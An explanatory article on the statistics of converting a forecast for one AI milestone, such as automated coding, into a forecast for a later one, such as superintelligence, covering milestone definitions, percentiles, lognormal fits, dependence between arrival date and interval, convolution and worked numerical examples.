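# How uncertainty adds up when one AI milestone forecast is converted into another

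## What it means to convert one milestone forecast into another

People who forecast progress in artificial intelligence (AI) usually estimate when future systems may reach certain milestones, or levels of ability. One forecaster estimates when AI will write all of a company's code, while another estimates when it will reach superintelligence, meaning it is far better than people at nearly every kind of thinking. Converting a milestone forecast means taking the date for one milestone and adding an estimate of the time from there to a later one, which gives a forecast for the later milestone.

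Readers often find a careful forecast for the automation of coding when they want a date for superintelligence, which the forecaster either didn't give or based on different assumptions. So they estimate how long it will take to get from the first milestone to the second and add that to the coding date. Forecasters do this too. In the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), Eli Lifland, a forecaster at that research group, recalls adding one year to a date for superhuman coding to get a date for AI that matches top human experts.

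The date of the first milestone is uncertain, often by decades. The time between the milestones is also uncertain, and the two uncertainties may have causes in common. Adding a single number of years to a single date leaves all of this out.

### The milestones

Milestones that sound alike can have very different dates. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the post that introduced the group's current forecasting model, cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median date for human-level AI was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another. So the definitions need some care. Five milestones matter most in the recent forecasts:

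- Superhuman coder (SC): an AI system that can do the coding work of an AI company's best engineer, much faster and cheaply enough to run in many copies.
- Automated coder (AC): AI that can do all of an AI company's coding without human programmers.
- Superhuman AI researcher (SAR): AI that can fully automate AI research, including the choice of which experiments to run.
- Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI): AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
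- Artificial superintelligence (ASI): AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

SC and AC are easy to confuse. SC was the headline coding milestone of *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) requires that the company could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the best of those engineers. AC has neither multiple and requires only that the AI, again on 5% of the company's computing power, get as much coding done as the human coders would without any AI. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) write in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that at AC, a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.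 *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes SC as "similar but somewhat stronger", so a forecaster who dates both should not put SC before AC.

The meaning of SAR has shifted in the same way. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) included the 30-fold speed and the 30-fold numbers in its definition of SAR as well, whereas in the later model the AI need only match the productivity of the company's best researchers. The AI Futures Project defines its two broadest milestones, TED-AI and ASI, by how well an AI could do people's jobs. A TED-AI, with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, could automate 95% of the remote-work jobs in the United States. An ASI could do those jobs so well that its lead over the best human would be twice the best human's lead over the median professional. Many forecasts instead use the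 term artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which people define differently. When the AI Futures Project labels a chart "AGI", it means TED-AI.

These distinctions matter more in November 2026 than they did a year ago. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that SAR will likely arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, and give a 35–65% chance that TED-AI will arrive before 2028. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this is somewhat too early and puts the chance of SAR in 2027 at a little under 50%. On either view, much of the remaining wait for superintelligence may come after SAR.

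### Timelines forecasts and takeoff forecasts

Forecasters divide the time until superintelligence into two periods and often study them separately. A timelines forecast covers the time from today to a milestone such as AC. A takeoff forecast covers the time from a milestone near full automation of AI research to superintelligence. In a "fast takeoff", that time is short.

Authors separate timelines from takeoff at different points. Kokotajlo and Lifland start takeoff at SC. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa counts the time to AC or SAR as timelines and the time from SAR to ASI and beyond as takeoff. (METR is an organisation that evaluates AI models.) Two takeoff estimates can therefore differ by the time from SC to SAR even if the forecasters agree about how AI will progress.

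Kwa's note also shows why readers end up doing conversions themselves. Its eight-parameter model gives a median date of 2032 for AI automating 99% of AI research and development. But the model does not separate research taste, the skill of picking and interpreting experiments, from software engineering, so Kwa offers its output only as a forecast of timelines. Anyone who wants to get a date for ASI from it needs a takeoff estimate from another source.

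That estimate is easy to misread, because a takeoff forecast often looks like an ordinary date. Kokotajlo and Lifland list April 2028 as their median for ASI, but that figure assumes SC arrives in March 2027, as it does in the AI 2027 scenario. Lifland's own median for SC at the time was 2030, so April 2028 was an estimate that takeoff would last about a year, not his forecast of when superintelligence would arrive. An estimate like this, which assumes the first milestone arrives at a stated time, is a conditional interval.

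### Describing an uncertain date

A forecast that is fit to convert is a probability distribution, which divides 100% of the probability among all the dates on which the milestone might arrive, however distant. A reader with no statistics can picture this as 1,000 possible futures, in which likely kinds of future appear often and unlikely kinds seldom. Each future has its own arrival date for the milestone, so the reader can line the futures up from the earliest arrival to the latest.

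A percentile is a position in that line. The 10th percentile is the date by which the milestone has arrived in 100 of the 1,000 futures, and the 90th is the date by which it has arrived in 900. The median is the 50th percentile, the date by which it has arrived in half of them. The 80% range runs from the 10th percentile to the 90th, so a forecaster who gives an 80% range thinks there is an 80% chance that the true date falls inside it.

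Forecasts of AI milestones are nearly always right-skewed, meaning they have a long tail of late dates. This is because a milestone that has not been reached yet cannot have a date in the past, but nothing limits how late it may be. Lifland's December 2025 forecast for AC is an example, although Lifland has since moved to earlier dates. The AI Futures Project gives its 10th percentile as mid-2027, its median as mid-2032 and its 90th percentile as 2085. The median is only five years after the 10th percentile, while the 90th percentile is more than fifty years after the median.

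Takeoff estimates are also skewed, sometimes more severely. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% range around that April 2028 median runs from June 2027 to after 2100.

Skew makes the mode, which is the single most likely year, differ from the median, and people loosely call either one "the forecast". When AI 2027 came out, 2027 was its authors' mode, and their medians were later, as Kokotajlo and colleagues explain in a note they added to prevent misunderstandings. Even so, the AI Futures Project complained that several newspapers, including the *Guardian* and the *Independent*, had compared the old mode with a newer figure from a model with its parameters set to their medians. Such a comparison can make a change of mind look larger than it was.

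The mean is the average of the dates in all 1,000 futures. If the dates in the latest tenth of the futures each moved a century later, the median would stay the same, but the mean would move ten years later. In a right-skewed forecast, the mean therefore usually falls after the median, sometimes long after. If the milestone never arrives in some of the futures, the mean has no finite value. The median still exists as long as those futures are fewer than half, which is a good reason to describe AI forecasts by their percentiles.

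The standard deviation measures spread as a kind of typical distance from the mean. It is the square root of the average squared distance between each future and the mean. It follows simple rules when two uncertain quantities are added, which makes it attractive for conversions. But squaring gives the most distant futures a lot of influence, so in a forecast with a long tail, the standard deviation can mostly reflect what the forecaster believes about the latest few percent of outcomes.

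Correlation describes how two quantities move together, on a scale from −1 to 1. In the picture of 1,000 futures, each future now has an arrival date for the first milestone and a gap between that date and the later milestone. The correlation is positive if futures with later arrival dates tend to have longer gaps, negative if they tend to have shorter ones, and zero if there is no straight-line trend. Independence is a stronger condition than zero correlation. Two quantities are independent if learning one would not change the forecast for the other in any way.

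Correlation here describes a forecaster's beliefs. It can't be measured from past cases, as the correlation between height and weight can, because superintelligence will arrive at most once. A forecaster can instead ask, "If I learned that coding automation was coming much sooner than I thought, would I change my estimate of how long it takes to get from there to superintelligence?"

### The identity and the questions it leaves open

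The whole conversion rests on one line:

S = T + D

T is the arrival date of the first milestone, in years from the day of the forecast. D is the interval, the time from the first milestone to the later one. S is the converted date, when the later milestone is reached, counted from the same day as T. If a reader converts a forecast for coding automation (AC) into one for superintelligence (ASI), T might be the wait for AC, D the time from AC to ASI, and S the wait for ASI. The interval D is a length of time, not a statistical "confidence interval", which is a range of percentiles.

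D cannot be negative if reaching the later milestone requires everything the earlier one does, but it can be zero. Kokotajlo and Lifland point out that coding is part of AI research, so SC cannot come after SAR. They give a 15% chance that the first SC will already be a SAR.

Within any one future, the identity is true by definition and requires no assumptions about AI. But forecasters have to work with summaries of many futures, and the identity may not hold for those. The median of S may not equal the median of T plus the median of D, and the ends of the 80% ranges may not add up either. To get a distribution for S, the reader has to decide three things.

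D could account for very little of the uncertainty in S, or for most of it, depending on whether the forecaster knows less about the arrival date or about the interval.

The spread of S depends partly on how D is related to T. If D tends to be short when coding automation comes early, then early futures reach superintelligence very early and late ones very late, so S is more spread out than it would be if D and T were unrelated. If D tends to be long when coding automation comes early, the two effects partly cancel and S is less spread out.

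Nobody has yet watched AI go from automated coding to superintelligence, so it is largely unknown whether D depends on T. A forecaster who treats the two as independent, which is the easiest option, is making a claim about how AI will develop and needs to justify it.

### Which direction counts as positive

Positive dependence means that early arrival goes with a short interval.

A positive correlation between the arrival date, T, and the length of the takeoff, D, means that a later arrival tends to go with a longer takeoff. The sign is easy to reverse because "short timelines" describes a length of time, while "fast takeoff" describes a speed, and a higher speed means a shorter time. Someone who compares arrival dates with takeoff speed will get a negative correlation from the same beliefs.

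| Relation between T and D | Early arrival goes with | Late arrival goes with | In the usual vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive dependence | a short interval | a long interval | short timelines, fast takeoff |
| Negative dependence | a long interval | a short interval | short timelines, slow takeoff |
| Independence | no change in the interval | no change in the interval | timelines carry no information about takeoff |

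Both positive and negative dependence have support within a single group of forecasters. In the AI Futures Model, shorter timelines tend to come with faster takeoff, which is positive dependence. Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped build the model, wrote in the AI Futures Project's announcement of it that this might not be correct. He said part of him expected takeoff to be extremely fast if timelines turned out long, which would be negative dependence.

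## Preparing the two estimates before adding them

A reader who takes an arrival date from one forecast and an interval from another usually has to adjust them before adding them. The interval may start at a different milestone from the one whose arrival was forecast. The forecasters may have published only three percentiles, while the calculation needs a whole distribution. The interval may also rest on assumptions that conflict with the arrival date.

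### Starting the interval where the arrival forecast ends

An interval added to a milestone forecast needs to start at that milestone. If it starts at a different one, the reader also needs a separate estimate of the gap between the two. For example, AI 2027 estimates the time from the superhuman coder (SC) to superintelligence (ASI). Adding that estimate to a forecast for the automated coder (AC), a weaker milestone, leaves out the time from AC to SC and dates superintelligence too early. Adding an AC-to-ASI interval to an SC forecast counts the time from AC to SC twice and dates superintelligence too late.

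If the interval starts when the company first has the system, the arrival date also needs to be for internal availability, not public release. Lifland and Jurkovic forecast when the leading company will have an SC internally, which may be months before the public sees it. Their evidence comes from released models, so they subtract the company's lead over its own public products, with an 80% range of about a week to six months.

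Only calendar time belongs in S = T + D, but some published durations are in other units. Lifland and Jurkovic measure the gaps between their milestones in months of progress at the 2024 rate. Kokotajlo and Lifland first estimate how many years human researchers would need without help from AI. For the step from the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) to the superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR), a milestone on the way to ASI, their median is 19 of these human-only years, or about four calendar months once they allow for AI doing the research.

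### Turning percentiles into a distribution

Forecasters often publish only a median and an 80% range, so the reader has to choose a shape for the full distribution. A common choice for a waiting time is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows the bell-shaped normal curve. A lognormal quantity is always above zero, and its distribution has a long right tail. The distribution is also symmetrical in ratios, so if the 90th percentile is five times the median, the 10th percentile is a fifth of the median.

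Besides the median, a lognormal needs one number, σ (sigma), which is the standard deviation of the logarithm. On a normal curve the 10th and 90th percentiles lie 2.563 standard deviations apart, so

σ = ln(p90 / p10) / 2.563

where p10 and p90 are the ends of the 80% range and ln is the natural logarithm. The mean is the median multiplied by e^(σ²/2).

The "feedback loops" gap in Lifland and Jurkovic is a good case to work through. It is the extra progress needed to get from AI that can do large coding projects with ready-made tests to AI that can do them from a vague description with no tests. Lifland's median is 6 months and the 80% range is 0.8 to 45 months, at the 2024 rate of progress. Lifland got those ends by multiplying rough guesses together with help from the chatbot o3-mini, so their precision means little. The calculation goes as follows:

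- The ratio of the ends is 45 / 0.8 = 56.25, and its logarithm is 4.03.
- Dividing by 2.563 gives σ ≈ 1.57.
- The mean is 6 × e^(1.57² / 2), or about 21 months.

The mean gap of 21 months is three and a half times the median, and 78% of the futures have a gap shorter than the mean. About 61% of the mean comes from the longest tenth of the gaps, those above 45 months. Lifland's published range gives no information about how long those gaps are, so the mean depends mostly on the choice of a lognormal distribution and very little on anything Lifland estimated.

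There is a quick check on whether a lognormal fits. Its median must equal the geometric mean of the two ends, which is the square root of their product. The feedback-loops gap passes exactly (√(0.8 × 45) = 6) because Lifland and Jurkovic modelled it as a lognormal in the first place. For an arrival date, the check has to use the wait from the day of the forecast, since the ratio of two calendar years means nothing. Here it is for the three forecasts of AC in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, in months from August 2026:

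| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Median if lognormal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 5 | 15 | 44 | 15 |
| Halstead | 5 | 29 | 281 | 37 |
| Lifland | 10 | 41 | 530 | 73 |

Kokotajlo's forecast passes. Lifland's fails badly, because its late tail is too long even for a lognormal. A reader who fitted one to the ends of Lifland's range would move the median from January 2030 to September 2032 without noticing. (All three forecasters have moved to earlier dates since August, but the problem of fit is the same.)

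A simple fix is to use one σ below the median and another above it. For Lifland, σ is ln(41/10) / 1.28 = 1.10 below the median and ln(530/41) / 1.28 = 2.00 above it. The divisor is 1.28 because each half covers half the distance between the outer percentiles. The curve has a step at the median, which looks odd on a chart, but it matches all three published percentiles. If the forecaster has released the simulated dates, it is better to use those than to fit a curve.

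Forecasters sometimes give probabilities instead of percentiles. In December 2025, Lifland put the chance of getting from AC to ASI at 30% within one year and 60% within three years, according to the AI Futures Project. Two such points determine a lognormal, in this case one with σ ≈ 1.41, a median of about 2.1 years and an 80% range from four months to 13 years. The upper end is an extrapolation, since Lifland's figures stop at three years.

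Some headline dates should not go into any of these formulas because they come from running a model with every parameter set to its median. The AI Futures Project warns that this output can differ significantly from the median of the model's simulations, which is the figure to use in a conversion.

### Open-ended tails and "never"

Four days after publishing their forecast, Lifland and Jurkovic changed one 90th percentile from "2050" to ">2050". They had originally put 10% of the probability after 2050, but now put more than 10% there, without saying how much or how it is spread over later years. With a median of 2030, the share after 2050 could be anything from just over 10% to nearly half.

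Fitting a lognormal to the lower half of a forecast with an open upper end can badly understate the upper tail. In the AI 2027 takeoff estimate, Kokotajlo and Lifland start from SC in March 2027 and put the 10th percentile for ASI three months later and the median 13 months later. A lognormal through those two points has its 90th percentile at 56 months, in late 2031, but their published figure is ">2100". The upper tail comes from futures in which software progress stalls, so it can't be inferred from the lower half of this forecast.

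A better method is to keep the late futures as a separate group labeled "after 2100", without dates. The reader has to decide how much probability to give the group, and can run the conversion with 10% and then with 20% to see whether it matters. The dates within the group often don't matter, because the later milestone can't come before the earlier one. If an arrival date is after 2050, the converted date is too, so any percentile of S that falls before 2050 stays the same however the reader spreads out the tail.

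The standard deviation, by contrast, depends heavily on how long the longest intervals are. Suppose the interval is one year in nine-tenths of the futures and very long in the rest. If the long interval is 75 years, the standard deviation is about 22 years. If it is 1,000 years, the standard deviation is about 300. Nobody has grounds for choosing between 75 and 1,000. In one step of their calculation, Kokotajlo and Lifland reach a 90th percentile of a million human-only years, which they think is probably too high. A mean or standard deviation calculated from numbers like that is arbitrary.

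Some forecasters give a reason for shortening the tail. In the AI Futures Project's August 2026 update, Brendan Halstead argues that AI would also automate hardware design and production, which the group's model leaves out, and that this would make takeoffs longer than five years quite unlikely. Halstead therefore gives each simulated takeoff a maximum length of two, five or ten years, or no maximum, with equal probability. This is better than cutting the tail at the edge of a chart because readers can see the reason and disagree with it.

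The chance that a milestone never arrives has to be calculated separately. If the first milestone has a 5% chance of never arriving, and the later one has a 10% chance of never following it, the later milestone arrives in 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% of futures. S then has no 90th percentile, so the entry for it is "no date". The median of S is the point by which the later milestone has arrived in half of all futures, or about 58% (50 / 85.5) of the futures in which it ever arrives. Dropping the "never" futures and recalculating gives a median that is too early.

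Published figures often combine "late" and "never". According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo gave a 6% chance in December 2025 that AGI would still not exist in 2050, which covers both a later arrival, such as in 2060, and no arrival at all. How that 6% is split between the two does not affect any percentile that falls before 2050.

### When the interval may be zero

The first system to reach one milestone may already meet the next. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder (SC) will also be a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). They reason that people are bad at guessing which skills will be hard for AI, so coding could be the last research skill it masters. Skills might also transfer, so that an AI that has learned to code at that level can do the rest of the research too.

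A lognormal gives no probability to an interval of exactly zero, so futures with a zero interval need to be handled separately. In 15% of futures, the interval D is zero and the converted date equals the arrival date. For the other 85%, Kokotajlo and Lifland use a lognormal with a median of 4 human-only years and an 80% range of 1.5 to 10. Across all futures, the median falls to about 3.4 years and the 10th percentile is zero.

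A reader can often spot such a lump from the published range alone. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% range for SAR begins in March 2027, the month in which they assume SC arrives. For that interval, the formula for σ would require dividing by zero, and replacing the zero with a small number such as 0.01 years would give a σ that depends mostly on the number chosen.

The lump also depends on both definitions. SC can't come before AC, and under the AI 2027 definitions a SAR must also be an SC. So under those definitions, the chance that the first AC is already a SAR is at most 15% and probably lower.

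### What the interval estimate assumes

An unconditional interval averages over all the dates on which the first milestone might arrive. The AI 2027 takeoff estimate is conditional on SC in March 2027, and several parts of it depend on that date. A reader with an SC date of 2035 therefore can't assume that the same 13 months apply and write down 2036.

The date SC arrives affects which obstacles Kokotajlo and Lifland take seriously. They consider that getting from SC to SAR might require a scientific breakthrough, and guess that this would take humans roughly 2 to 15 years. They keep the guess that low partly because they think most barriers to SAR in 2027 would also have blocked SC in 2027, so if SC has arrived by then, those barriers are probably absent. If SC doesn't arrive until 2035, something delayed it for eight years, and that may have been one of those barriers. By 2035, researchers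 might have removed it for all of AI research or only for coding, and the 2027 estimate doesn't cover either case.

The calculation also depends on the date. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that the work needed to get from SAR to SIAR depends on how many times the total stock of past research has to double. They put that stock at about 10 years of research when AI first matches a median researcher, which in their scenario is around March 2027. In their central case, SAR takes another 5 years, so the stock grows by a factor of 1.5. The next step needs twice as many doublings, or a factor of 1.5² = 2.25. That takes the stock from 15 to about 34, which is 19 more years of human-only work.

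Now suppose eight more years of research have raised the starting stock to 18. If SAR still takes 5 years, the same formula gives about 15 years for the next step. But if SAR still needs the stock to grow by a factor of 1.5, the next step takes about 34 years. The original estimate doesn't determine whether to hold SAR's duration or the growth factor fixed, so a later date could make the interval shorter or longer.

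Computing power would be different in 2035 too. Kokotajlo and Lifland based their starting conditions on what they expected the leading company to have in 2027, then assumed that training compute stops growing. This partly explains their very late tail, since no new hardware arrives to speed up a stalled software effort. The later AI Futures Model lets compute grow, which the AI Futures Project says makes both very fast and very slow takeoffs less likely. An interval estimated without compute growth doesn't match an arrival forecast that includes it.

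The forecasters themselves have changed the interval when the date changed. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that AI was progressing at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They lengthened the scenario's one-year takeoff by the same factor as the period before it, so that it ran from late 2027 to mid-2029. If they had only moved the start date, it would have ended in late 2028. Slower progress before takeoff may not mean a slower takeoff, but readers who add the old interval unchanged are also making an assumption about takeoff speed, and can easily do so by accident.

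The two estimates must also assume the same conditions. Lifland and Jurkovic assume no large catastrophe, no serious disruption to supply chains and no slowdown imposed by governments or by the companies themselves. The AI Futures Project admitted in August 2026 that its earlier forecasts had been unclear about slowdowns. Its supplementary material implied that the forecasters had adjusted for them, but some had explicitly assumed there would be none. All its forecasts now assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Combining one of them with an older forecast, or with a survey whose respondents may have allowed for regulation, produces a date that neither assumes the fastest feasible development throughout nor fully accounts for slowdowns.

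Even when the conditions match, they have to hold for longer after the conversion. "No slowdown" has to hold until T for the arrival forecast, but until S for the converted one. If there is an 80% chance of no slowdown before SC, and then a 70% chance of none between SC and superintelligence, the converted forecast applies to only 56% of futures. The assumption may well be more likely to fail in the second period. Lifland and colleagues call for a pause, or at least a substantial slowing of frontier development, because they expect SAR in 2027.

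### Why subtracting medians doesn't recover the interval

If a forecaster has published dates for both milestones but no interval, subtracting one median from the other may not give the median interval. Kokotajlo and Lifland publish the interval as well as the dates. Their median for SIAR is November 2027 and their median for ASI is April 2028, five months later, but the median interval in their simulation is 0.16 years, or about two months.

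The reason is that the future in the middle of the line for one milestone is usually not in the middle for the other. Take three equally likely futures:

| | Arrival date (T) | Interval (D) | Converted date (S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future A | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Future B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Future C | 9 | 1 | 10 |

Subtracting the median of T (2 years) from the median of S (6 years) gives 4 years, but the median interval is 1 year. Subtracting the means gives the correct mean interval if both means are finite, but AI forecasts with open tails rarely have a usable mean.

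Subtracting the ends of the 80% ranges fails for the same reason, and having both full distributions wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose one forecast gives even odds that the first milestone arrives in 1 year or in 5, and another gives even odds that the later milestone arrives in 6 years or in 10. If an early first milestone always comes with an early second one, the interval between them is always 5 years. If it always comes with a late second one, the interval is either 9 years or 1. Both pairings are consistent with the two forecasts, even though the interval is certain in the first case and very uncertain in the second.

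The November 2026 update from Lifland and colleagues has the same limitation. It gives separate chances for SAR and for top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which aren't enough to work out the chance that TED-AI follows within six months of SAR. To find that chance, a reader needs simulated futures that contain both dates, or a forecaster's direct answer about the interval, preferably for more than one arrival date.

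## How much spread the interval adds if the two are independent

If the arrival date T and the interval D are independent, D has the same distribution for every arrival date, so the two forecasts fully determine the distribution of the converted date S. This assumption may be false for AI milestones, but it simplifies the calculation and isolates the effect of the interval's own uncertainty on the result.

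### The convolution formula

Two dice are the easiest case. A total of 4 can come from 1 and 3, from 2 and 2, or from 3 and 1. Each of these has a probability of 1/6 × 1/6 = 1/36, so the chance of a 4 is 3/36. The textbook chapter *Sums of Independent Random Variables* uses this example to introduce convolution, the rule that gives the distribution of a sum of two independent quantities. In whole years, the rule is

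P(S = s) = Σ P(T = t) × P(D = s − t)

where the sum runs over every possible arrival year t. To find the chance that superintelligence arrives in exactly year 10, take each year in which coding automation might arrive. Multiply the chance of that year by the chance that the interval is just long enough to end in year 10, then add up the products.

Another textbook chapter, *Limit Theorems*, shows that independence matters at only one step. For any two quantities, the chance of a given total is the sum of the chances of all the pairs that produce it. If the quantities are independent, the reader can calculate the chance of each pair by multiplying two separate chances. Otherwise, the reader needs to know the chance of each pair directly.

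When dates can fall at any moment, an integral replaces the sum:

f_S(s) = ∫₀ˢ f_T(t) f_D(s − t) dt

Here f is a density, a curve whose area over any period is the probability that the value falls in that period. The integral runs from 0 to s because neither T nor D can be negative.

Most readers want the chance that the later milestone arrives by some deadline. For that, the formula becomes

P(S ≤ s) = ∫₀ˢ f_T(t) F_D(s − t) dt

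where F_D(x) is the chance that the interval lasts x years or less. With a deadline ten years away, a future in which coding automation arrives in year 3 leaves seven years for the interval, and one in which it arrives in year 9 leaves only one.

These integrals have no exact solution for most pairs of curves, including two lognormals. A spreadsheet can get very close by dividing time into months and using the first formula, but simulation is usually less work.

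### Simulating the sum

The recipe has five steps:

1. Draw an arrival date T at random from its distribution.
2. Draw an interval D at random from its own distribution, ignoring the T just drawn.
3. Add them to get one converted date S.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and keep every S.
5. Sort the results from earliest to latest and read off the percentiles.

The share of results that fall on or before a date is the chance of reaching the later milestone by then.

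Other fields have long used this method. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), from the International Organization of Legal Metrology, gives a more general version. The US Government Accountability Office's *Conducting a Cost Risk and Uncertainty Analysis* describes the same procedure for adding up a program's uncertain costs.

Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of draws, so ten times the precision takes a hundred times as many draws. With 10,000 draws, an estimated probability near 50% is typically off by about half a percentage point. This error is much smaller than any forecaster's uncertainty about the inputs, so running millions of draws would add little.

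A random draw from a lognormal is its median times e^(σz), where z is a random draw from a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the forecast needed different values of σ below and above the median, the first applies when z is negative and the second when z is positive. If the interval has a 15% chance of being zero, D is zero in 15% of the rounds. Rounds in which a milestone never arrives stay in the sorted list, after all the dates.

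### How the standard deviations combine

There is a shortcut for the standard deviation. Its square is called the variance, and Grinstead and Snell, in *Expected Value and Variance*, prove that the variance of a sum of two independent quantities is the sum of their variances. So the standard deviations (SD) combine as

SD(S) = √(SD(T)² + SD(D)²)

In any one future, the distance of S from its mean is T's distance from its mean plus D's. Squaring this sum gives the squares of the two distances plus twice their product. If T and D are independent, the positive and negative products cancel on average, leaving only the squares, so the variances add. Without independence, the products may not cancel. In an extreme case from Grinstead and Snell, one quantity is always the negative of the other, so their sum is always zero and has no variance.

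The two standard deviations therefore combine like the short sides of a right triangle, with the standard deviation of S as the long side. If one standard deviation is much smaller than the other, the result is barely larger than the larger one. The table shows the results for an arrival date with a standard deviation of 5 years. Its last two columns also assume that T and D are normally distributed, which makes S normal too.

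| SD of the interval (years) | SD of the converted date (years) | Increase | Width of the 80% range (years) | Chance that S falls over 10 years after its mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | none | 12.8 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 5.10 | 2% | 13.1 | 2.5% |
| 3 | 5.83 | 17% | 14.9 | 4.3% |
| 5 | 7.07 | 41% | 18.1 | 7.9% |

An interval SD of one year adds almost nothing to the uncertainty of the converted date, so reducing it further would barely change the forecast. An interval SD as large as the arrival date's own makes the converted date 41% more uncertain, which is too much to ignore. Between these two cases, the size of the effect depends on what the reader wants to know. An interval SD of 3 years widens the 80% range by only about two years, but it nearly doubles the chance of a date more than ten years later than the mean.

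The percentage the interval adds to the spread depends on the size of its uncertainty relative to the arrival date's. Suppose the takeoff interval's SD stays at 3 years while new evidence cuts the arrival date's SD from 5 years to 2. The converted date's SD falls from 5.83 years to 3.61, but the interval now adds 80% to the arrival date's SD, up from 17%.

Daniel Kokotajlo's August 2026 forecast for the automated coder has an 80% range 39 months wide. The lognormal fitted to Eli Lifland's December 2025 chances of getting from there to superintelligence has an 80% range almost 13 years wide. If that interval were added to Kokotajlo's forecast, most of the uncertainty in the resulting date would come from the interval. Lifland's own August forecast for the automated coder has an 80% range of more than 43 years, and the same interval would add comparatively little to its late end. The interval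 deserves more attention as forecasters become more confident that full automation of AI research is close.

The square-root rule works less well when the interval has a very long tail. In the earlier example, the interval lasts one year in nine-tenths of futures and 75 years in the rest. Adding it to an arrival date with an SD of 5 years gives a converted date with an SD of nearly 23 years, more than four times as large. Yet nine-tenths of the futures move by exactly one year. If the arrival date follows a normal curve, the median of S is only about 1.7 years after the median of T, and the 10th percentile of S is about 1.3 years after that of T. For skewed forecasts, it is safer to run the simulation and compare percentiles.

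### Nine futures worked by hand

Suppose the first milestone arrives in 2, 5 or 12 years and the interval is 1, 3 or 10 years, with each value equally likely. Both distributions are right-skewed, like most AI forecasts. If the two are independent, each of the nine combinations has probability 1/9. Each cell of the table gives the converted date for one combination.

| | D = 1 | D = 3 | D = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
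| **T = 2** | 3 | 5 | 12 |
| **T = 5** | 6 | 8 | 15 |
| **T = 12** | 13 | 15 | 22 |

In order, the converted dates are 3, 5, 6, 8, 12, 13, 15, 15 and 22 years from now.

The mean of T is 6.33 years and the mean of D is 4.67, which add up to 11, exactly the mean of the nine converted dates. The variances are 17.56 and 14.89, and their unrounded values add up to 32.44, exactly the variance of the converted dates. The SD therefore rises from 4.19 years for the arrival date to 5.70 for the converted date.

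The median of T is 5 years and the median of D is 3, which add up to 8, but the median of the nine converted dates is 12. Adding the medians would therefore put the typical date for the later milestone four years too early, and only four of the nine futures reach it within 8 years.

These results depend on giving the nine cells equal weight. If early arrival tended to go with a short interval, the same six starting numbers would give a different spread and possibly a different median.

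### Adding three years to every date

A shortcut is to skip the table and add the median interval, 3 years, to each arrival date. This gives converted dates of 5, 8 and 15, each with a probability of 1/3. The SD stays at 4.19 years because every date moves by the same amount.

| Chance of reaching the later milestone within | Adding 3 years to every date | Full distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0 | 1/9 |
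| 5 years | 1/3 | 2/9 |
| 8 years | 2/3 | 4/9 |
| 12 years | 2/3 | 5/9 |
| 15 years | 1 | 8/9 |

The fixed shift overstates the chance that the later milestone arrives within 5 years, giving 1/3 when the full distribution gives 2/9. It understates the chance of arrival within 3 years, which it puts at zero. It puts the chance of arrival within 15 years at 1, although the full distribution gives a 1/9 chance that the milestone doesn't arrive until year 22.

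A single shift, whatever its size, can match only one feature of the converted forecast at a time. Adding the mean interval of 4.67 years gives the right mean, but it makes the earliest possible date 6.67 years away and so removes the 2/9 chance of arrival within 5 years. Adding 7 years gives the right median but rules out arrival before year 9. A single shift is good enough when the interval's uncertainty is small compared with the arrival date's and the reader only needs the middle of the distribution.

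### Why medians fail to add

We can see why the medians don't add by dividing the futures into four groups, according to whether the arrival date is before or after its median and whether the interval is shorter or longer than its median. If the two are independent and neither can land exactly on its median, each group contains a quarter of the futures. S is earlier than the sum of the medians when both are below their medians, and later when both are above. The other half of the futures combine an early arrival with a long interval, or a late arrival with a short one, and whether the median of S is earlier or later than the sum of the medians depends on them.

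In symmetrical distributions, a value is as likely to fall a given amount below the median as above it, so the mixed futures split evenly between early and late, and the medians add. In right-skewed distributions, values above the median tend to be further from it than values below, so more of the mixed futures usually end up late, as they do in the nine-cell table. If arrival is 3 years earlier than its median and the interval is 7 years longer than its median, S comes 4 years after the sum of the medians. If arrival is 7 years late and the interval is 2 years short, S is 5 years late.

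As with subtracting medians, the middle future for S may not be the middle one for T or D. In the table, the middle future for S has the earliest arrival, in 2 years, and the longest interval, 10 years.

The mean of S is the mean of T plus the mean of D, whether or not T and D are independent, provided both means are finite. To find the mean of S, a reader adds up the converted dates from all the futures and divides by the number of futures. Each converted date is an arrival date plus an interval, so their total is the total of the arrival dates plus the total of the intervals, whichever interval goes with which date. Grinstead and Snell report that people sometimes call this result the "First Fundamental Mystery of Probability".

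The difference between the mean and the median also matters for hospital budgets. *How should cost data in pragmatic randomised trials be analysed?* reports a median cost of £1,053 and a mean of £1,110 for a group of hysterectomy patients. The median may describe a typical patient, but the total bill is the mean multiplied by the number of patients, and using the median would understate it. AI forecasters often lack a usable mean because their forecasts have open tails, and the medians they can use can't simply be added together.

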